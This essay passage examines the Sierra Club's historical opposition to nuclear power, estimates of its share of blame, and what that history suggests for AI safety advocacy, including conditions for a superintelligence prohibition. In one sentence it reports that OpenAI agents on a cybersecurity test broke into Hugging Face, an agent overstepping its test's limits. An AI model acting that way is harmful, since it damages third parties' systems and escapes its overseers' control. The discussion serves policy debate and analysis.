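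On an effective altruism forum, a commenter from the energy industry said the shorthand "regulation killed nuclear power" is mostly untrue as people use it. Another commenter, confident that overregulation had played a huge part historically, replied that what would make reactors cheaper now is a different question. The first commenter then deferred on the history. Separating the two questions seems right, because even if rules did most of the damage in the 1970s, repealing them would not bring back the suppliers and experienced crews the industry has since lost.

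The oil crisis could have ended differently, as it did in France. The French government responded with a huge reactor programme, which it announced without public or parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. French protesters had much less success than American ones. But American utilities were mostly private companies that had to raise their own money, so France is imperfect evidence of what the United States would have done without protesters.

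Germany is a better example of opponents doing measurable harm. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government responded to mass protests by deciding to close its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of them caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

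In the United States, weak demand and high borrowing costs best explain the sudden stop of 1974 and 1975. Tighter rules, delays and public fear better explain why reactors remained unattractive afterwards, and activists probably had most of their influence here. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* credits the movement of the 1970s with "massively increasing the cost of nuclear energy" by frightening people about radiation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the same movement with creating whatever safety culture the industry had, because activists had to learn each plant's faults to oppose it credibly. Both could be true, since some of the extra cost may have paid for real safety improvements.

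A reader of Ngo's talk who is also publicly critical of mainstream environmentalism objected that environmentalists were not solely responsible for the decline of nuclear power. Ngo answered that he had never said they were, but admitted that saying "caused" without qualification was sloppy.

### How much to blame on the Sierra Club

AI Impacts estimates what Americans lose each year because new reactors are too expensive to build. It assumes that nuclear power replaces a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours. This would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if the reactors replaced coal, or about 2,000 if they replaced gas.

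Estimating the Club's responsibility requires two more numbers, and both are guesses. Suppose activism of all kinds accounts for between 10 and 60 percent of the missing reactors, and the Club for between 2 and 20 percent of the effect of activism. Multiplying these shares gives the Club between 0.2 and 12 percent of the total.

| Fuel that reactors would replace | Deaths a year from the missing reactors | Club's part, low shares | Club's part, high shares |
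|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 2,000 | 4 | 240 |
| Coal | 20,000 | 40 | 2,400 |

The estimate runs from 4 to 2,400 deaths a year, a factor of 600, of which the guessed shares account for a factor of 60. Poberejsky and Gex find that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths had it displaced fossil fuels. Under the same shares, the Club would be responsible for between 4,600 and 276,000 of those deaths, still a factor of 60. Poberejsky and Gex attribute the loss to Three Mile Island, so anyone who blames activists for all 2.3 million deaths has skipped the hardest part, estimating how much of the loss activists caused.

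The lower estimates of the Club's share of the blame seem more plausible. Schrepfer notes that Friends of the Earth took the more militant line after the 1969 split. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied much of the technical case against the cooling systems, and the Club lost its biggest ballot campaign. But percentages of blame are crude, because the causes multiplied one another. A two-year delay that campaigners won in court did much more damage when interest rates were high, and nobody can say how much of that damage was caused by the campaigners and how much by the Federal Reserve.

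### The Club's position after 1979

After Three Mile Island, the Club extended its opposition. According to its policy page, the board asked in 1980 that NRC commissioners and staff come from people "not committed by past experience to the nuclear industry." This was meant to ensure independence, but it would also exclude many of the people who knew reactors best. In 1986 the board opposed funding for research on breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run. It also opposed developing power plants based on fusion, which joins light atoms together, citing radioactive tritium, the plants' cost and the difficulty of dismantling them.

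The board's 1974 resolution made a solution for spent fuel a condition of new reactors, yet the Sierra Club's *High Level Radioactive Waste* (1987) policies opposed a federal plan for interim storage. One of the Club's objections was that the interim site would distract officials from building a permanent one, so it is only partly fair to accuse the Club of setting a condition and then trying to keep it from being met.

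The economic growth condition probably survived until the amendment of 10 September 2016. In June of that year, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sierra Club* still quoted "unnecessary economic growth" as a reason for the Club's opposition. The article is hostile to the Club, but its wording matches the old resolution, and the Club's policy page lists no earlier amendment. By then the Club was using growth as a selling point, and its *Energy Resources Policy* promises that efficiency and renewable energy "will be the engine of new economic growth."

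In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Sierra Club was debating whether to soften its opposition to nuclear power. Michael Brune, the Club's executive director, wrote to the paper to deny it and called nuclear power "a bridge to nowhere."

The Club softened its position slightly the next year. Mann and Simons (2017), in *Clarifying Sierra Club policy and protocols related to nuclear subsidies and bailouts*, told its chapters to oppose by default subsidies and longer lives for existing reactors, but let them request exceptions because utilities might replace a closed reactor with coal and gas. A chapter had to show that the whole deal strongly favoured clean energy, and both the Club's anti-coal campaign and its anti-nuclear team would review the request. The reason for allowing exceptions is in tension with the memo's opening assurance that clean energy was increasingly ready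 to replace nuclear power without natural gas, but it shows that Mann and Simons had recognised the problem that the two dissenting scientists raised in 1974.

In 2023 the Club's Council of Club Leaders voted 30 to 8, with 6 abstentions or other votes, to step up opposition to nuclear power, which it called "a false climate solution". The draft resolution that led to the board's vote in May 2024 dates the original policy to 1970, four years too early. This small error lends some support to Lorenzini's complaint that environmentalists hold the position by rote.

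The Club's stance at least partly fits the definition of lock-in, since the Club replaced the reason it dropped with new ones about cost and climate. But it has had safety concerns throughout, and its stance could still be right without its first justification.

### The revival, and the case for the Club today

American policy has moved much further than the Club has. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, points to recent pro-nuclear bills that passed Congress by 361 to 10 and 86 to 14. California's legislature voted almost unanimously to keep Diablo Canyon open, though the state's environmental lobby was united against it. The institute concludes that anti-nuclear groups have lost most of their influence, but warns that they still have large budgets and allies among Democrats.

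The revival has since gained richer supporters in AI companies. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote in November 2025 that these companies were seeking between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. (A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is fast-tracking reactors for them at the expense of safety. All this has happened while the Sierra Club still objects to nuclear power, which suggests that opposition did not lock the country's policy in place.

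The physical effects are taking longer to reverse. AI Impacts found that no American reactor begun since 1978 had been completed by 2023, apart from two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Campaigners share the blame for this with the utilities, manufacturers and regulators of the 1970s. More recent closures have other causes too, and Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists cheap gas and slow growth in demand among them.

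The best case for the Club's position now is that reactors are expensive and slow to develop. Estimates from the investment bank Lazard, which AI Impacts reproduces, put electricity from new American reactors at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour in 2020, against $26 to $54 for onshore wind and $29 to $42 for large solar farms. The AI Now Institute says that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop. Money spent on wind and solar could therefore cut emissions sooner and by more, without adding radioactive waste. These prices leave out much of the cost of supplying power when there is little wind or sun, and counting it would strengthen the case for reactors. The Sierra Club also concedes that its policy means the country will need more renewable energy to displace fossil fuels. The argument is still a serious one, and it does not depend on exaggerating the danger of radiation.

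The cost argument also differs from the one in the Club's resolution, whose conditions did not include price, and it works only against new reactors. Lazard estimates that keeping an existing reactor running costs $29 per megawatt-hour, about the same as the cheapest wind and solar. *Nuclear exit, the US energy mix, and carbon dioxide emissions* (Jacoby and Paltsev, 2013) used a model of the American and world economies and found that a nuclear phase-out would raise carbon dioxide emissions under the policies of the time. The Club's call to close working reactors is therefore much harder to defend than its opposition to building more.

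## Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Some people who regret the campaign against nuclear power still want to slow down AI. The blogger Scott Alexander made their case in 2023. He accepted that society had lost a great deal by blocking reactors and new housing, but argued that AI differs from most technologies because people could lose everything on a bad bet, rather than only part of what they have.

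### The size of the worst case

Alexander's argument uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet that a gambler can repeat. Suppose a gambler wins a double-or-nothing bet 75 percent of the time and always stakes a fraction *f* of her money. Each win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

0.75 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*).

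This is highest when *f* is 0.5, which gives growth of about 14 percent per bet. Staking everything produces a higher average result after ten bets, 58 times the starting sum against 9 times from staking half. But that average comes entirely from the 6 percent of gamblers who win all ten bets, and the rest have nothing left.

A reactor accident can kill people and force everyone out of a region, but the loss is partial because the survivors can build safer reactors or give up nuclear power. Alexander saw AI as a different kind of risk: "Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%."

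The Kelly rule is weaker evidence than this suggests. It suits someone who cares about long-run growth, whereas a gambler who valued every extra dollar equally would stake everything. It also forbids any bet with a chance of total ruin, however small, so people who took it literally would have to close particle colliders over one-in-a-trillion worries. The decision should depend on how likely ruin is. Developers can also divide the stake by releasing one system, watching what happens and then building the next. This is sound Kelly betting as long as people can recover from each step and can recognise in advance any step they could not recover from.

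Defenders of the warning can fairly reply that many opponents of nuclear power also believed they faced an intolerable gamble. Brower, for example, thought reactors demanded a perfection nobody could attain. These opponents could have used Alexander's argument unchanged, so it helps AI safety advocates only if the advocates have better evidence about the odds than those opponents had.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. These insiders see a serious risk, whereas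 in 1974 the head of reactor safety at the Atomic Energy Commission was telling reporters that there might never be a major accident. But the AI figures are judgments, and nobody can check them against a record of past failures. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, said in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, that he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would come about. He did not rule it out, and he conceded that lawsuits would be useless if it happened.

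In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, since people were able to investigate and respond afterwards, as they do after a reactor accident.

### Who the advocates are

A second reply is that AI safety advocates want the technology to succeed. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that safety researchers and AI developers both hope for a technological utopia and expect it to be built by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work. The two groups disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give AGI human values.

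The essay divides environmentalists into those who want less economic activity, those who want abundant energy from sources other than fossil fuels, and those who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner. It likens AI safety researchers to the last group, which includes people who scrub sulphur from coal smoke, and calls it unsurprising that these researchers often join or found AI companies. People who badly want a technology have a reason to notice when it has become safe. The 1974 resolution, by contrast, included curbs on economic growth among its conditions.

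The Sierra Club's history weakens this reply. In the 1950s Brower promoted reactors as an alternative to dams, and by 1974 he was leading the argument against them. Members of a movement can lose the hopes they once shared, and the movement can also recruit people who never had them.

The second process is well under way. When the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, people from well outside AI research signed it. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who saw "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called it "completely unnecessary." Moore and others wanted AI tools that cure diseases. They share the researchers' hope for technology, but they don't believe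 AGI is the best way to get what they want.

Opponents of data centres have even less in common with the researchers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among the voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

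*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that data centres featured in Democratic campaigns at every level of the ballot in Texas. The new senator wants to end a sales tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money and then gave billions to data centres.

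These votes provide almost no evidence about AI safety advocates. A resident can use a chatbot every day and still not want to pay for the data center that runs it. The disputes resemble the Club's early objection to a reactor at Bodega Head, which was about the site rather than nuclear technology.

The Sierra Club precedent does matter for the coalition that AI safety advocates may join. Waging Nonviolence (2026) urges readers to go "all-in on AI resistance" and dismisses the idea that AI will benefit humanity as an industry bluff. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, allies with these views would have no reason to stop opposing it. The shared-goals argument is accurate about the researchers, but it will apply to a smaller share of the movement as the rest of it grows.

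### Restraint and accidents

The history of nuclear power also gives campaigners some encouragement, because it shows that people can hold back a valuable technology. Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, briefly studied protest movements against several technologies and estimated that protests raised the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. A 2010 law extending the life of the reactors was expected to earn energy companies around €73 billion in extra profits, but the government reversed course the next year. It closed the last plants in April 2023, even though energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

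Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a similar point about the United States, which began and finished almost no reactors in the 45 years after 1978. Someone told this in advance might have predicted a nuclear war or a police state, but the nuclear industry stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger concludes that a decades-long pause in AI could work through ordinary laws, without the worldwide police state that Matthew Barnett thinks a permanent pause would probably need. He grants that AI research is easy to do remotely and that software is easy to copy. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators could start with those companies.

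Both this lesson and the warning depend on the claim that opponents or regulators stopped reactors that would otherwise have been built. In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing were much of the reason reactors weren't built, so the American case is a poor guide to restraining a technology that companies are racing to build. Germany is a better precedent for restraint, and also better evidence for the warning, because closing its reactors led to more deaths from air pollution.

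An article in Just Security draws a different conclusion from the same history, arguing that safety work protects a technology because accidents destroy public trust. It cites a statistical analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that after Chernobyl countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. To prevent an AI equivalent, it recommends light oversight, with government testing of advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and emergency plans agreed with industry.

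The 72 percent figure probably overstates the accident's effect, at least in the United States, where reactor orders had collapsed four years earlier. The loss of public support is better documented. On this reading, the Club's most useful contribution was its part in the hearings on emergency cooling. Refusing to build reactors did not make the existing ones safer, but specialists at the hearings exposed a weakness that engineers could investigate and fix.

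The two lessons conflict on what to do after an accident. Just Security warns that a disaster would bring restrictive laws and let China take the lead. Harrison observes that Fukushima set off the German protests, and suggests that "warning shots" from AI might have a similar effect. Advocates of a pause could therefore gain politically from the kind of accident that safety work is meant to prevent.

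### Conditions for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's statement, shared on 22 October 2025 in *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), opposes a technology until certain conditions hold, as the 1974 resolution did. It would prohibit building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

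Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to show how such a prohibition could work. The table compares the three texts.

| | 1974 resolution | October 2025 statement | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a condition is met? | Nobody named | Scientists and the public, with no named body | A council, at first the United States and China |
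| What evidence would count? | Not specified | Not specified, beyond wide agreement | Perhaps years of success in solving problems of AI control, agreed methods, and safeguards against misuse |
| When does someone review it? | No date | No date | No date, and the halt could last decades |

The Club's drafters could have specified who would decide when the problems with nuclear power had been resolved. Days before the accident at Three Mile Island, the National Wildlife Federation's *Moratorium on New Nuclear Electrical Generating Plants* (1979) called for a halt until the problems had been resolved "to the satisfaction of the Congress." Proposition 15 would have left the decision to the California legislature.

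Without an outside judge, the Sierra Club has decided for itself whether its conditions are met. The draft resolution it considered in 2024 states that the problems "have not been addressed" but cites no study or test. A group can also leave out its conditions when it states its position. One Sierra Club policy page says that the Club opposes new fission reactors and doesn't mention the conditions.

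Supporters of the 2025 statement reply that it was never meant to be a law. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball said that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. The "until proven safe" condition troubled him because he could not see how the research needed to prove safety would go on. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

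In the debate a month later, Tegmark gave more detail. Companies would have to show that the risks of a new system were acceptably small to an agency he called an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. Independent experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence. He modeled this on nuclear regulation. As he described it, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

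That is an awkward example to offer people who think regulation ruined nuclear power. But a fixed limit differs from the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard that Ngo complained about, because an engineer can meet it and stop. The harder problem is calculating such a limit for AI. Ball noted that aviation regulators certify parts and procedures and do not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could do the equivalent for a system with so many uses.

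Ball also predicted that people whose jobs or businesses AI threatens would use the regulator to block it. The statement's demand for public buy-in could be used the same way. Better engineering could in principle satisfy the scientists, but the data centre votes show that the public can reject AI projects over electricity bills. Public buy-in therefore resembles the 1974 condition on economic growth, which no reactor builder could meet. The difference is that a democracy has a good claim to decide, for whatever reasons, whether to build something that could transform everyone's life.

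The statement has the advantage of being narrower than the resolution in one respect. It opposes a kind of AI that its supporters hope nobody has built yet, whereas the Club opposed a type of power plant that was already running. Putting the statement into practice would remove much of this advantage. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and by their own figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these could let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power. They acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, but think it is worth the loss.

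### Safeguards for advocates

Heninger (2024) gives detailed advice in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. American environmentalism had support in both parties in the 1980s and then became one of the country's most partisan causes. He thinks its leaders made a mistake when they allied with Al Gore and the Democrats without also courting rising Republicans. His main recommendation is to build relationships in both parties, including with congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and to keep trying after one side turns hostile. He also advises activists to:

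- avoid badly designed bills, such as the failed energy tax of 1993, which gave opponents something to rally against;
- keep out of unrelated causes;
- work on local issues, where party loyalty matters less;
- be honest about uncertainty.

Heninger cautions that he is drawing on a single movement, and he blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than the activists.

Some of this advice is hard to combine. Data centre campaigns are local and cut across party lines, but they would draw AI safety advocates into disputes about water and tax breaks. The advice to be honest is also hard to follow. In the debate, Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll behind this figure found that 5 percent supported the current course of unregulated development, which does not mean that everyone else opposed a race.

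Bipartisan alliances would not have prevented the Sierra Club's 1974 decision, because the Club turned against reactors well before environmentalism became partisan. Allies in both parties help a movement get what it asks for, so they will make the damage worse if it asks for the wrong thing. Others doubt that such alliances are possible. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests ways to interest the right in AI safety but describes polarisation as almost inevitable, and its author refuses to pose as a conservative.

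*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* takes the advice about unrelated causes further. It compares advocates who take up other causes to someone who warns that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth but keeps commenting on zoning, which makes the warning hard to believe. One reader objected that AI would most likely kill everyone by first creating a dictatorship, which makes concentrated power part of the same danger, so advocates should worry more about who holds it.

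People also disagree about whether to build a mass movement at all. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects one to do more harm than good, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The computer scientist Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, recommends copying climate activists, whose methods he sums up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage." These methods can win attention, but Ngo fears they would drive away the experts who could tell a movement it was wrong.

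Ngo's safeguard is to give sensitive decisions to people of good character. Readers objected when he published his talk as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). One replied that "be virtuous" does not tell anyone what to do, because it matters which virtues environmentalists lacked. Another worried that advocates might not notice that the danger had passed and keep campaigning to stay relevant. An advocacy group could reduce that risk by stating, when it first makes a demand, what evidence would change its mind, who outside the group will judge that evidence, and when.
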